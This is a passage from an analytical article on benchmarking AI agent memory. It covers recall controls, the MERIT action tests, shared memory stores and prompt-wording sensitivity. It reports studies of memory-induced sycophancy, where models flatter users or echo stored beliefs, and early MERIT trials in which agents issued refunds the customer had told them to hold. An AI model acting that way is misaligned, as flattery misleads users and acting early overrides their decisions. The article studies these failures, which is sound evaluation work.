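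Dey and Viradecha found that MemPalace's 96.6% score did not come from the way it organises memories into "wings" and "rooms". A standard database that stores the text word for word gets the same result with its default search settings. An independent researcher had raised these points in a public audit, and the MemPalace maintainers accepted them and withdrew the disputed figures.

Any recall figure should include the value of k and the length of the history. If each result is a session, five random results from LongMemEval-S's 50 sessions include a given session 10% of the time. In a LoCoMo conversation with 28 sessions, ten random results include a given session 36% of the time, and a limit of 50 results always includes it because it covers the whole conversation.

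Even good retrieval does not guarantee a correct answer. When Wu and colleagues tested their best design for LongMemEval with three different models, 15% to 19% of all questions had the evidence in the first ten results and still got a wrong answer. Occasionally a model answered correctly after a failed search, mostly on updated facts, when the system found the new value but not the old one. The strict measure counts this as a failed search, though the answer needs only the new value.

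Retrieval can also fail because the fact is not in the store. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues manually tested the memory features of two assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, with short histories. Coze often failed to record facts that the user mentioned indirectly. ChatGPT usually recorded them but then lost details when it condensed its notes. An evaluator has to inspect the store after each session to distinguish these failures from a poor search.

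### Three controls

A memory score is hard to interpret without the same model's scores with no memory, with the full history in its context window, and with only the sessions that contain the evidence. The differences between these scores help locate the problem.

| Comparison | What the gap shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only minus no memory | How much the questions depend on the history | LongMemEval-V2, GPT-5.4-mini: 86.3% − 4.5% = 81.8 points |
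| Evidence only minus full history | How much the model loses by having to find the evidence in a long text | LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o: 92.4% − 64.0% = 28.4 points |
| Memory system minus full history | Whether the system beats reading everything | LongMemEval-S, Chronos with GPT-4o: 92.6% − 60.2% = 32.4 points |
| Evidence only minus memory system | How much better storage and retrieval could still raise the score | LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o: 92.4% − 92.6% = about 0 |

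The evidence-only score is an approximate ceiling for a given model and prompt. For GPT-4o on LongMemEval-S, the 7.6 points between this ceiling and a perfect score come from mistakes in reasoning, the answer key or the marking. The last row suggests that Chronos had already gained nearly all that better retrieval could give GPT-4o. However, the two scores come from different studies with different prompts, and Chronos could exceed the ceiling because it lets the model search and reason in several steps.

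An agent without memory should get most questions wrong, unless it knows the answers from training. A score somewhat above zero is normal if the test includes questions the agent should decline to answer. For example, an agent that always replied "I don't know" would get 30 of LongMemEval's 500 questions right, or 6%.

Developers of memory systems have more reason to run the full-history control than any other, because it could show that their system is unnecessary. Sen and colleagues list a full-history score in their comparison of systems that mostly use GPT-4o, but none for Opus 4.6, the model that produced the 95.6% score. The stronger model seems to depend less on the memory system. On a sample of 116 questions, removing the event calendar lowered Chronos's score by 34.5 points with GPT-4o but only 2.6 with Opus 4.6. Without a full-history score for Opus 4.6, we don't know how many of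 the 478 correct answers depended on the memory system.

Another useful control gives the model the most recent part of the history, cut to the number of tokens that the memory system supplies. In *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026), this control scored 73.0% on a set of short histories, compared with 96.8% for the best memory system, so accuracy depended heavily on which parts of the history were included. But the full history scored 97.9%, so a memory system wasn't needed to get the best accuracy on histories this short.

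### When the ranking depends on the length of the history

Spencer's July 2026 study also tested whether the best design for a short history remains the best for a longer one. A program chose the facts of six fictional users' lives and when each fact was true. A language model then turned them into nine weeks of chats and emails. At each of three points, Spencer asked 108 questions three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers.

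| Memory design | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a size limit | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Search over stored records | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Graph of facts and their sources | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Graph and summary combined | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Full history in context | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

The summary beat the graph by about 5 points at week 3, but the graph led by 12 at week 9. The summary has a size limit, so it drops old facts to make room for new ones. On questions about the earliest weeks, its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph, which keeps everything, rose from 94.4% to 100%. The full history also stayed close to 100% on these questions, which suggests that the summary failed because it had dropped the facts.

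The full history's score rose 6.5 points between weeks 3 and 9 even though the model had more to read, so the later questions were probably easier. The graph's higher overall score at week 9 therefore does not mean that its memory improved with time. Comparisons between designs in the same week are more reliable than the trend for any one design.

Six users are a small sample. With the original judge, the change in the gap between graph and summary favoured the graph for five users and was zero for the sixth (p = 0.063). When a second judge, a model from another developer, re-marked all the answers, the change favoured the graph for all six (p = 0.031, the lowest value this test can give with six users). The original judge put the combined design ahead of the full history at week 9, but the second judge put the full history slightly ahead. Spencer has released the combined design as a software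 library, and so has an interest in its success.

Even after nine weeks, these histories contain at most about 5,200 tokens, less than a twentieth of LongMemEval-S. The summary supplied about 1,200 tokens per question throughout. With a larger limit, it would probably have kept the old facts for longer, and the graph would have overtaken it later or not at all. So week 9 has no special significance. A developer choosing a memory design should test it on histories of several lengths, including some that exceed its size limit, up to the longest that users are likely to build up.

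## Testing whether memory changes what an agent does

In a recall test, the question prompts the agent to search its memory, but real requests rarely do. A customer who asked in March to receive refunds on a gift card may say in June only that they want to return a lamp, and the agent has to realise that the earlier conversation matters. An agent that can answer "Where do I like my refunds to go?" may still refund the card used for the purchase because nothing in the request prompted it to check.

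An action test scores memory by what the agent does. *DolphinBench* (2026) describes the extra difficulty as having to "know to remember". It requires that each test be passable for an agent with perfect memory but not for one without memory. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), the request leaves out information that a tool needs, and the agent has to infer it from past sessions. In the lamp example, the missing information is where the refund should go.

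### Planting a fact and testing it later

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduced MERIT, a benchmark of tool-using tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Each episode is one session with a simulated user, and four to six related episodes form an arc. The following example of a customer support arc uses one of MERIT's task types, agreed refunds, but the lamp and the amounts are invented.

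1. **Plant.** The customer and the agent agree on a $40 partial refund for a scratched lamp. The customer tells the agent not to issue it yet.
2. **Update.** In a later session, they change the amount to $55. Only the hardest tasks include this step.
3. **Probe.** In another session, the customer asks for the refund they agreed on, without repeating the amount. The agent has to call the refund tool with $55.

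Other episodes in the arc need no memory. They show whether the agent can use the tools at all.

Two safeguards keep an agent from passing a probe without memory. When a program generates the tasks, a leak check confirms that the required value is in neither the probe's text nor the starting database. No two facts in an arc share a value, so the agent can't get the right value from another task.

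MERIT also counts a probe as a success only if the required database change happens during the probe itself. In early trials, some agents issued the refund during the plant episode, although the customer had told them to wait, so the database was already correct when the probe began and the agent passed without doing anything. In the pilot study, 22 probes began with the change already made, and all count as failures. Leaving them out would arguably be fairer, since they provide no evidence about memory, but 22 cases among 9,940 episodes make little difference.

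### Five forms of memory

Mishra and Mishra ran the pilot with gpt-4.1-mini as the agent, once with simple versions of each form of memory and once with better ones. They then ran 13,500 more episodes with gpt-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, bringing the total to 23,440 episodes and $42.57 in model fees.

Without memory, the agent completed none of the pilot tasks that depended on an earlier episode but 83% to 100% of those that did not, so poor tool use did not cause the failures. The table gives success rates on updated facts in the pilot with the better versions. Each range covers the three domains.

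| Form of memory | What the agent receives in a later episode | Success on updated facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.00 |
| Full replay | Transcripts of all earlier episodes, in order | 0.95–1.00 |
| Embedding retrieval | The stored passages closest in meaning to the request | 0.35–0.70 |
| Summary | A summary that a model rewrites after each episode | 0.70–1.00 |
| Fact store | A list of facts in which a new value overwrites the old one | 0.75–1.00 |
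| Fact store and retrieval together | Both of the above | 0.50–0.80 |

Retrieval can return both the $40 and the $55 refund without marking which is current. A fact store deletes the $40 when it records the $55, and a rewritten summary usually drops it too. Full replay keeps both amounts, but their order shows which came last. Combining the fact store with retrieval did worse than the fact store alone in all three domains, because retrieval brought back old values the store had deleted.

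The later runs are stronger evidence because they cover three models and repeat the gpt-4.1-mini tests with three random seeds. Summaries beat retrieval on updated facts by 44 percentage points with gpt-4.1-mini (95% confidence interval 36 to 53), 38 with GPT-4.1 and 28 with Claude Haiku 4.5. With retrieval, gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75 on the support tasks across the three seeds, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded that retrieval works well or that it fails more often than not.

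How a developer builds a memory can matter as much as which form it takes. The simple version of the summary just cut off old text, and scored between 0.00 and 0.15 on updated facts. But upgrading the fact store made it worse in IT operations. When a language model replaced the hand-written patterns for picking out facts, success on tasks that combine several facts fell from 1.00 to 0.40. MERIT tested only one or two versions of each form, so its ranking may not hold for a commercial product of the same type.

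#### Retrieving a fact and using it

On the updated facts, embedding retrieval supplied the current value in 55 probes, and the agent acted on it in 30. The reported success rates imply 60 probes in total, which would mean that retrieval found the right value about 92% of the time but the agent completed only half of the tasks. Measuring only retrieval would have missed most of the failures, because in 25 probes the agent received the right value and did not act on it.

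Some of the 25 failures had a cause other than the agent ignoring an amount it knew. Mishra and Mishra found that agents sometimes chose the old value, averaged the two, or asked the user. An agent that could not tell which amount was current would probably also have failed a recall question. MERIT doesn't include direct recall questions, so it can't measure how often an agent can state a fact but fails to act on it. A researcher could measure this by giving two copies of the agent the same memory, then asking one for the amount and the other for the refund.

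Tasks that combine several facts give clearer evidence of unused memory, because they contain no outdated values. With full replay, agents still failed to use all the required facts in up to half of these episodes, depending on the domain. These failure rates are slightly too high, because the program that searches the tool calls for each value can miss one written in a different format. A person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the program on seven, and in all seven the agent had used the value.

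#### When a capable agent refuses to act

MERIT's users follow scripts, its three domains are synthetic, and its main results come from small or older models. Mishra and Mishra also ran the updated refund and address tasks on two stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the earlier pattern, scoring 0.75 with retrieval and 1.00 with a summary, a fact store or full replay. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.75 with full replay, although it had every transcript.

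The transcripts show that Opus 4.8 remembered and quoted the amounts. It declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's approval because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. MERIT scores this as a failure, though a company might well want this behaviour, since a customer who keeps raising the amount of an agreed refund from one session to the next looks like a fraudster.

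Mishra and Mishra therefore recommend comparing each model's scores with its own full-replay score. A low replay score shows that storage isn't the only problem, but someone still has to read the transcripts to identify the cause. With gpt-4.1-mini, full replay also fell to 0.60 on the support tasks that combine several facts, because the agent failed to put the facts together.

### What memory costs

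A memory system uses tokens to store facts and to read them back, so MERIT also measures how much success each extra dollar buys:

(success with memory − success without) ÷ (cost per episode with memory − cost per episode without).

On the easy support tasks, the fact store raised success from 0.00 to 1.00. It also raised the cost of an episode by $0.0002, from $0.00046 without memory to $0.00066. That is 1.00 / 0.0002 = 5,000 more completed tasks per extra dollar. Mishra and Mishra report 4,839 because they used unrounded costs. Full replay cost $0.00126 per episode, $0.0008 more than no memory, so even a rise from 0.00 to 1.00 would give only 1.00 / 0.0008 = 1,250 more completed tasks per extra dollar.

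The measure counts only tasks that need memory, and a company usually pays for memory on every task. If one task in ten needed memory, the fact store would yield about 500 extra completed tasks per dollar. That is still cheap, so a developer has more reason to choose a memory system for its reliability than for its cost. Longer histories could change this, because the cost of full replay grows with every session.

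### When memory makes an agent worse

Mishra and Mishra also corrupted 10% or 30% of the stored records in the support tasks. With 30% of records out of date, the success rate fell by 25 percentage points for the fact store combined with retrieval. It fell by 20 points for the fact store alone, but that drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could be due to chance.

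These figures measure lost benefit and probably understate the harm from bad records. An agent with no memory already scores 0 on these tasks, so bad records cannot lower the score further. But an agent without memory might ask the customer for the amount, while an agent with an outdated record might pay the wrong amount, and both would score 0. An evaluator who wants to measure harm should count wrong actions separately from tasks the agent left undone.

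Few other tests measure this. *Always-On Agents* notes that STALE, a benchmark of outdated memories, checks whether an agent recognises that a value is old, but not whether it avoids tool calls that rely on it. The survey also describes MEME, which tests whether a change to one memory reaches others that depend on it. When an update should have spread to other entries, systems spread it in 3% of cases. If a customer moves house, for example, such a system may store the new address but keep the old delivery instructions.

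An agent can avoid acting on outdated memory by checking the current state first. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026) tests this on mobile phones, where an agent must decide from the request alone whether to search its memory, the phone's apps or both. Adding more recent records to the memory helped with tasks about the present but hurt on tasks about the past, because the newer records competed with older ones. Overall success changed by less than three points, so neither effect was visible in the average. A test therefore needs some tasks where the latest value is correct and some where an earlier value is.

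#### Memories that do not belong in the answer

A correct memory can also do harm if the agent uses it where it is irrelevant. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, gave 18 models a list of between 4 and 16 facts about a user, followed by a request. They tested for two kinds of failure. In cross-domain leakage, a fact from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. For example, a model might bring up a user's poor school grades when asked about a medicine. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model flatters the user or agrees with a stored belief when the question calls for an objective answer. For example, it might praise a risky investment because the user considers themselves a shrewd investor. (Both examples are invented.)

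The benchmark has 200 requests for each kind of failure. Another 100 requests do need a stored fact, so a model cannot do well by ignoring its memory. A judge model scored the answers.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
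| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o had low leakage but also a 53.0% failure rate on helpful memories, so it may have leaked little partly because it made little use of its memory. But a model can use helpful memories almost every time and still leak much less than most, as Claude Opus 4.5 did.

These rates do not measure how often the failures happen in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built the benchmark with a search program that kept changing the memories and requests to make models fail. They also count a leakage or sycophancy case as failed if any of three answers is bad. A model that gives a bad answer 40% of the time would fail 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of such cases if its three answers were independent. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. Leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers swapped in memories from other test cases, and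 sycophancy fell substantially when they removed the memories. So the memories caused much of the bad behaviour, though some sycophancy remained without them.

Filtering the memories was a poor remedy. In one experiment, the model received only memories similar enough to the request. At the strictest setting, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When another language model chose the memories, leakage fell to 31% and failures on helpful memories rose less, from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy hardly changed. A belief about investing is relevant to a question about investing, so a relevance filter will tend to let it through.

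*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) varies how much a stored preference should count. Sometimes the agent should ignore it because the task requires a fact or because current evidence contradicts it. In other cases, the preference applies to one person but not another, has since changed, or is what the agent needs. Neither MemSyco-Bench nor PersistBench replaces testing what an agent does. PersistBench covers chat assistants without tools, so it can't show whether an irrelevant memory would also lead an agent to order the wrong product.

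### Learning from earlier work

An agent's memory can hold lessons from earlier work as well as facts about a customer. For example, an agent that has struggled with a tool could note what worked and do the next job better. The *Continual Learning Exam* tests this with 600 professional assignments, arranged in 120 sequences of five. An agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next.

In one sequence, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes in newer versions that affect the team's chip. It then measures the effects of one bug, adapts the fixes to the old design, reviews the chip's security, and writes a notice for customers who own an even older chip. For the notice, the agent must rerun tests from the bug measurement and the security review on different hardware.

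Three things could carry over between assignments, and the exam treats them differently.

- **The model's parameters** stay fixed throughout.
- **Files and application records** last for one sequence. The next sequence starts with fresh ones.
- **Notes, skills and other memories** that the harness stores last for the whole exam.

The exam's categories of useful knowledge are tool skills, earlier data, strategies, user preferences and professional rules. An agent that keeps its notes could therefore apply a lesson from an accounting task to a legal one.

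#### Separating learning from repetition

Because each assignment is new, an agent can't pass by repeating an earlier answer. But a high score does not show that the agent learned from experience, because it may have been able to do all five assignments from the start.

The exam compares two complete runs. In one, the agent may submit each assignment once. In the other, an agent that fails learns which category of requirements it missed and may submit again. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, the best of 17 combinations of harness and model, passed 42.2% of assignments with one submission and 47.7% with two. The median gain was 5.3 percentage points.

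Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt, which would raise the pass rate even if the agent learned nothing. The feedback may also help an agent fix its current assignment without teaching it anything useful for later ones. Because a pass unlocks the next assignment, one lucky resubmission can add several passes.

Results within a sequence are also hard to interpret. With one submission, the median agent continued from the first assignment to the second in 50% of its sequences, and from the fourth to the fifth in 75% of those that reached the fourth. This increase does not prove that agents improved, because only the sequences that suited the agent got that far. The overall pass rate falls with each assignment, but that does not prove a failure to learn either, because the assignments get harder. The average checklist grows from about 19 items to 37, and a submission has to satisfy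 every item. An agent that met each item independently with probability 0.98 would pass a 19-item checklist 68% of the time and a 37-item checklist 47% of the time.

The *Continual Learning Exam* identifies the control that would isolate learning between sequences, but does not report running it. In this control, the researcher would reset the harness to its initial state before each sequence and keep the model, tasks, feedback and budgets the same. If an agent that kept its notes then outperformed the reset agent, the difference would be due to what it had retained.

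Testing whether an agent learns within a sequence requires a different comparison. The exam lets an agent start at a later assignment, such as the third, with prepared files from the earlier ones. A researcher could compare this agent with one that had completed the first two assignments, giving both the same files. Both agents would have to attempt the third assignment in every sequence. Otherwise, the experienced agent would attempt it only in sequences where it had succeeded on the first two.

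A memory reset also has to be complete. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents over several sessions, gives every combination of model, random seed, experimental condition, run and code repository its own memory. Otherwise, an agent in the no-memory condition could read notes left by an agent in another condition, and the difference between the two conditions would shrink for reasons unrelated to learning.

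Even with such controls, a score would depend on the harness as well as the model. With two submissions, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in the OpenClaw harness. The harnesses differ in much more than how they store experience, so this gap can't be attributed to memory alone.

### Stores that several agents write to

So far, each store has served a single agent. Companies also let several agents read and write the same store, so one agent can act on what another learned. Sharing a store also creates problems that a single agent seldom has. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes several, all of which could affect a shop.

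- **Conflicting writes.** One agent records that a customer wants refunds on a gift card, and another records a credit card. Both entries stay in the store, and a third agent has no principled way to choose.
- **Stale entries.** One agent updates a delivery address while another continues to use the old one.
- **Unclear authorship.** An entry says that a refund has approval, but not who wrote it, when, or on what evidence. It could be a manager's decision or another agent's guess.

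Few tests are dedicated to shared memory stores, and those described here all date from June 2026 or later. *GateMem* (2026) compares 14 earlier memory benchmarks and finds that eight have no shared memory and the other six have it only to a limited degree.

#### Conflicting writes

When memory entries conflict, many systems keep the latest one. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) compares this with a rule that scores each claim from 0 to 1 on how recent it is, how good its evidence is, and how reliable its author has been, then averages the three scores. If two claims' averages are less than 0.05 apart, the rule keeps both and leaves the older one active.

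Suppose an agent offers no evidence for a claim that contradicts a day-old database record, and both authors have a neutral reliability of 0.5. With the default settings, the record scores (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.633 and the new claim scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.600. The gap is 0.033, so the record stays active and the claim waits for review. A rule that always kept the latest entry would replace the record with the unsupported claim.

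On a synthetic set of conflicts, keeping the latest entry led to an incorrect overwrite in 23.3% of the cases it decided, compared with 12.7% for the scoring rule. But the rule decided only 57.7% of all cases, compared with 96.6% for keeping the latest entry. For every 100 conflicts, the rule made about 22 fewer wrong decisions and 17 fewer correct ones, and left about 39 more undecided. The rule is therefore better only where a wrong entry does more than about 1.8 times (39 / 22) as much harm as an undecided conflict. On a data set of rumours and another of questions with conflicting sources, the rule's decisions were not significantly more accurate.

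The order of writes to a shared store can also affect test results. When Jlassi and colleagues submitted the same entries one after another, the store always ended in the same state. When they submitted the entries at the same time, the final state matched in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on two others. No entry was lost, but a different one could end up active. A test of a shared store should therefore log the order of writes and include repeated runs.

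Software that tidies the memory store can introduce errors. Margalit and colleagues tested one commercial memory service and found that its filter for near-duplicates could reject a correction before the service checked it for contradictions. For example, the filter might treat an entry that changes "12 Elm Street" to "14 Elm Street" as a duplicate. The service did keep good records of authorship. In all 50 test cases, the researchers could trace an entry back through four steps to the right writers.

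#### Copies that look like evidence

If one agent reads a claim in a shared memory store and writes it back in its own words, the next agent may see two sources where there is only one. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. Over six rounds, six agents receive information, some of it false, and propose entries for the store. The researchers decide in advance which sources are copies, so they know how much independent support each claim has. Another agent, the consumer, then answers a question using only the store. The tests used three small open-weight models and Claude Opus 5.

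When the store held one false claim and nothing to contradict it, the consumer, which had no other source, repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of cases. When the store also held a true claim, the consumer gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and mentioned both in another 29%. Keeping contradictory claims in the store can therefore be safer than deleting one of them too early.

None of the practical rules for admitting entries worked in every case. Rules that required two independent sources blocked word-for-word copies but usually accepted reworded ones, and they rejected at least 87% of true claims. A rule that trusted only authoritative types of source did best overall, and under it the consumer repeated false claims in 6% to 9% of cases. But when the researchers labelled a reworded false copy as an official document, the consumer repeated it 70% of the time. Even knowing exactly which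 sources were copies did not solve the problem, because two independent sources can both be wrong.

The false entries came mainly from the original information, however, not from repetition. Li and colleagues stopped teams of Claude Opus 5 agents from reading the store, under a policy that admitted every claim. The agents then proposed about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. Whether repetition does more damage under a rule that counts supporting sources remains untested.

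#### Who may read an entry

*GateMem* tests a single assistant that many people in a hospital, office, school or household write to and question. The assistant must answer people who are entitled to the information, withhold it from those who are not, and stop revealing what someone has asked it to delete. The overall score is U × (1 − A) × (1 − F), where U is the share of legitimate requests it handles correctly, A is the rate of access violations and F is the rate of failures to forget.

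With the full history in its context, GPT-5.4 had U = 0.896, A = 0.339 and F = 0.045 in the office setting. Its overall score was 0.896 × 0.661 × 0.955 = 0.57. A recall test would have measured only U, and would not have shown that the assistant mishandled a third of the requests it should have refused or answered only in part.

Sharing a memory store can also make retrieval harder, even when no one is lying or looking for private information. *FluctlightDB* (2026), a memory database, returned the verified fact instead of a conflicting rumour in all 50 of its developers' test cases when each case had its own store. When all 50 shared one store, it did so in nine. The developers made the test deliberately hard by using similar wording across cases, but customer records in a real shop also resemble one another.

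*GateMem* and the tests by Li and colleagues both end with an answer to a question, so they do not show whether a bad memory entry leads to a bad action. MERIT's procedure could be adapted to test this. One agent would record the agreed refund, another would record the new amount, and a third that had seen neither conversation would have to pay the refund. Running the same arc with a single agent in all three roles would show how many failures come from sharing the memory store.

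## Measuring how prompt wording affects an agent's score and rank

Most of the scores so far come from one phrasing of the prompts. Another phrasing might have raised or lowered them, and if it affected some agents more than others, it might also have changed which agent came first.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) summarises two studies from 2023 that gave early evidence that prompt wording affects a model's score and rank. Sclar and colleagues found that a model's accuracy could vary by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompt formats. Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing an instruction could change the ranking of models, and called for evaluations to use several prompts. For agents, wording can also affect the steps taken before answering, such as whether the agent calls a tool.

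### How to run the test

A wording variant is a rewritten prompt meant to ask for the same thing as the original. A test with wording variants has five steps.

1. Choose one prompt to vary, such as the system prompt or a tool description, and keep all the others fixed. It is simplest to start with a single agent, because in a team a reworded prompt can also change the messages that other agents read.
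2. Write the variants.
3. Check that each variant asks for the same thing.
4. Run every system on every variant, with the same tasks.
5. Report each system's score on each variant, and the range of the difference between systems.

Researchers commonly write prompt variants either as templates shared across questions or as separate paraphrases of each task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski wrote five templates for each subject and put every question into all five. One template starts with the question and ends "Answer with the letter of the correct option only." Another shows the material first and ends "Respond with only the option letter." Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. Shared templates let researchers see which wording causes trouble, because each template keeps the same wording across questions. Separate paraphrases are closer to the variety of real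 requests, but the third paraphrase of one task has no particular connection to the third paraphrase of another.

#### Checking that variants are equivalent

Two requests to an agent are equivalent if they call for the same end state, and *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) is built on this idea. One of its tasks is to book a meeting about "Review" at 09:00 on January 1, 2026, and a program checks that the calendar contains that entry. The agent may take different steps under different wordings, as long as the calendar ends up the same.

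One program can score every variant of a prompt if they all ask for the same end state, but it cannot detect a variant that asks for a different one. Suppose an automatic rewriter changes "Review" to "Assessment" in a meeting title. An agent that follows the new request will create a meeting with the wrong title and fail, and the researcher will mistake the failure for sensitivity to wording. A safer check is to have someone who has not seen the original prompt write down the end state each variant asks for, then discard the variants that do not match the original.

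Careful researchers can disagree about whether two prompts mean the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues give "Book me a flight to NYC departing Friday morning" and "I need to fly to New York City, leaving on Friday AM" as an example of equivalent requests, but only the first tells the agent to book. An agent could reasonably answer the second with a list of flights, and a test that required a booking would mark that answer wrong.

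### The wording spread

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure how much wording affects a comparison between two systems, a and b. Let D(w) be the accuracy of a minus the accuracy of b under wording w. The wording spread is the range of this difference:

S = max D(w) − min D(w), taken over all the wordings w.

The following numbers are invented.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
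| Agent A | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Agent B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| A minus B | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.08 | 0.16 |

The spread is 0.08 − (−0.08) = 0.16. An evaluator would conclude that Agent A is clearly better using only wording 1, but that Agent B is clearly better using only wording 3. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski count a reversal only when each system leads by more than 0.05 under some wording, as both agents do here.

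The spread can also be zero when both agents are very sensitive, because a new wording that lowers both scores by 20 points doesn't change the difference between them. A company that has already chosen its agent should therefore look at that agent's own range, while someone comparing agents should look at the spread.

The spread is a range, so adding wordings can't reduce it. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski increased the number of wordings from five to ten for three models, the spread on questions about molecules grew by a median factor of 2.88 when the models used tools and 1.12 when they answered directly. A spread from five wordings is therefore not comparable with one from ten. Chance differences between runs also produce a spread above zero even if wording has no effect, so evaluators have to budget for repeated runs as well as extra wordings.

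### What a robustness ratio leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues tested prompt robustness in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 165 questions of GAIA's validation set and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Their score compares accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on the original wording:

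R = min(accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on the original, 1).

An agent that passes 80% of tasks in the original wording and 72% in the paraphrases scores 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9.

Most models scored close to the maximum on two similar measures, one for coping with faults such as failed tool calls and the other for coping with format changes such as renamed fields. Prompt robustness varied much more between models, and the newest ones were generally only modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with real technical failures but do worse when a prompt is paraphrased. On τ-bench, part of the drop in score may come from how the simulated user responds to the paraphrase.

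The score is easy to compare across benchmarks, but it can hide large effects. All the cases below are invented.

| Accuracy on the original | Accuracy on the five paraphrases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 on each | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 on each | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 on each | 0.8 |

The agent in the first row gains 15 points from rewording, so it is clearly sensitive to wording, but it gets a perfect score because its ratio of 1.25 is capped. The original prompt may have been a bad one for that agent. In the second row, accuracy depends heavily on the paraphrase, but the gains and losses cancel out. The last two rows have the same score, although one agent loses 18 points and the other loses 2.

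Averaging over tasks can also hide changes. An agent might pass 13 of the 26 airline tasks in the original wording and only the other 13 when the tasks are paraphrased. Its score would be 1 even though every result had changed.

The cap also makes stable agents look slightly sensitive to wording. Suppose an agent's true accuracy is 50% under every wording. By chance, it will do better on the paraphrases in some tests and worse in others. The cap lowers any ratio above 1 to 1 but leaves lower ratios unchanged, so the average score falls below 1. Publishing the uncapped ratio and the accuracy on each set of paraphrases would avoid most of these problems without any new runs.

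#### A drop with several causes

ReliabilityBench changes requests at two levels. The light level swaps synonyms, changes date formats and reorders constraints. The medium level adds paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of a request. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.88% on the original requests to 88.12% at the medium level, which would be a robustness score of 0.91 on the scale that Rabanser and colleagues use.

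Some of that drop has causes other than wording. A customer who asks for Tuesday and then says "sorry, Wednesday" has changed the request, and an agent that books Tuesday has missed information. Such tests are worthwhile because real customers change their minds, but they measure a different ability. But Gupta reports that success fell most steeply at the light level, which contains no distractions or corrections, so wording probably accounts for a good part of the drop.

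The sample is small, with 160 episodes per model at each level, half of them with deliberate tool faults. The drop therefore amounts to 14 more failures on the same 20 tasks. Gemini led GPT-4o by three episodes (1.88 points) on the original requests and trailed by one (0.63 points) at the medium level. Gupta also concludes that a simple agent design is more robust than one that reflects on its mistakes, but the difference is only two episodes. At the medium level, the simple design failed six more episodes than on the original requests, and the reflective one failed eight more.

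### How wording changes whether an agent calls a tool

Neither study explains why a paraphrase would make an agent fail, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found one cause. They gave six open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, questions about molecules, graphs, sheet music, financial tables and mathematics. Tools widened the wording spread for many pairs of models. Before the runs, they had predicted that tools would halve it, since a program returns the same answer however someone phrases the question.

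One question asks how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) a molecule contains, and the model has a tool that counts them. Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly under four of the five wordings. Under the other wording, which shows the molecule before the question, it started counting atoms in prose, ran out of tokens without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong.

To separate the possible causes, the researchers ran the same questions with the same wordings in several conditions. In one, the models reasoned without tools. In another, they could call tools by writing a line of text. In a third, the tools always returned "no information". In the supplied-report condition, the prompt already contained what the tool would have returned, so the models did not have to call it.

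On the molecule questions, the median spread for a pair of models was 0.17 with tools and 0.02 with the report supplied. The report is the same in both conditions, so the instability comes mostly from whether the model obtains it. Supplying the information directly is a useful control for any agent test, because an agent that then does well under every wording, but does badly under some wordings when it has to fetch the information, has a problem with fetching.

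#### The arithmetic of missed calls

Let c be the share of episodes in which a model calls a tool, a1 its accuracy in those episodes, and a0 its accuracy in the rest. Then

accuracy = a0 + c × (a1 − a0).

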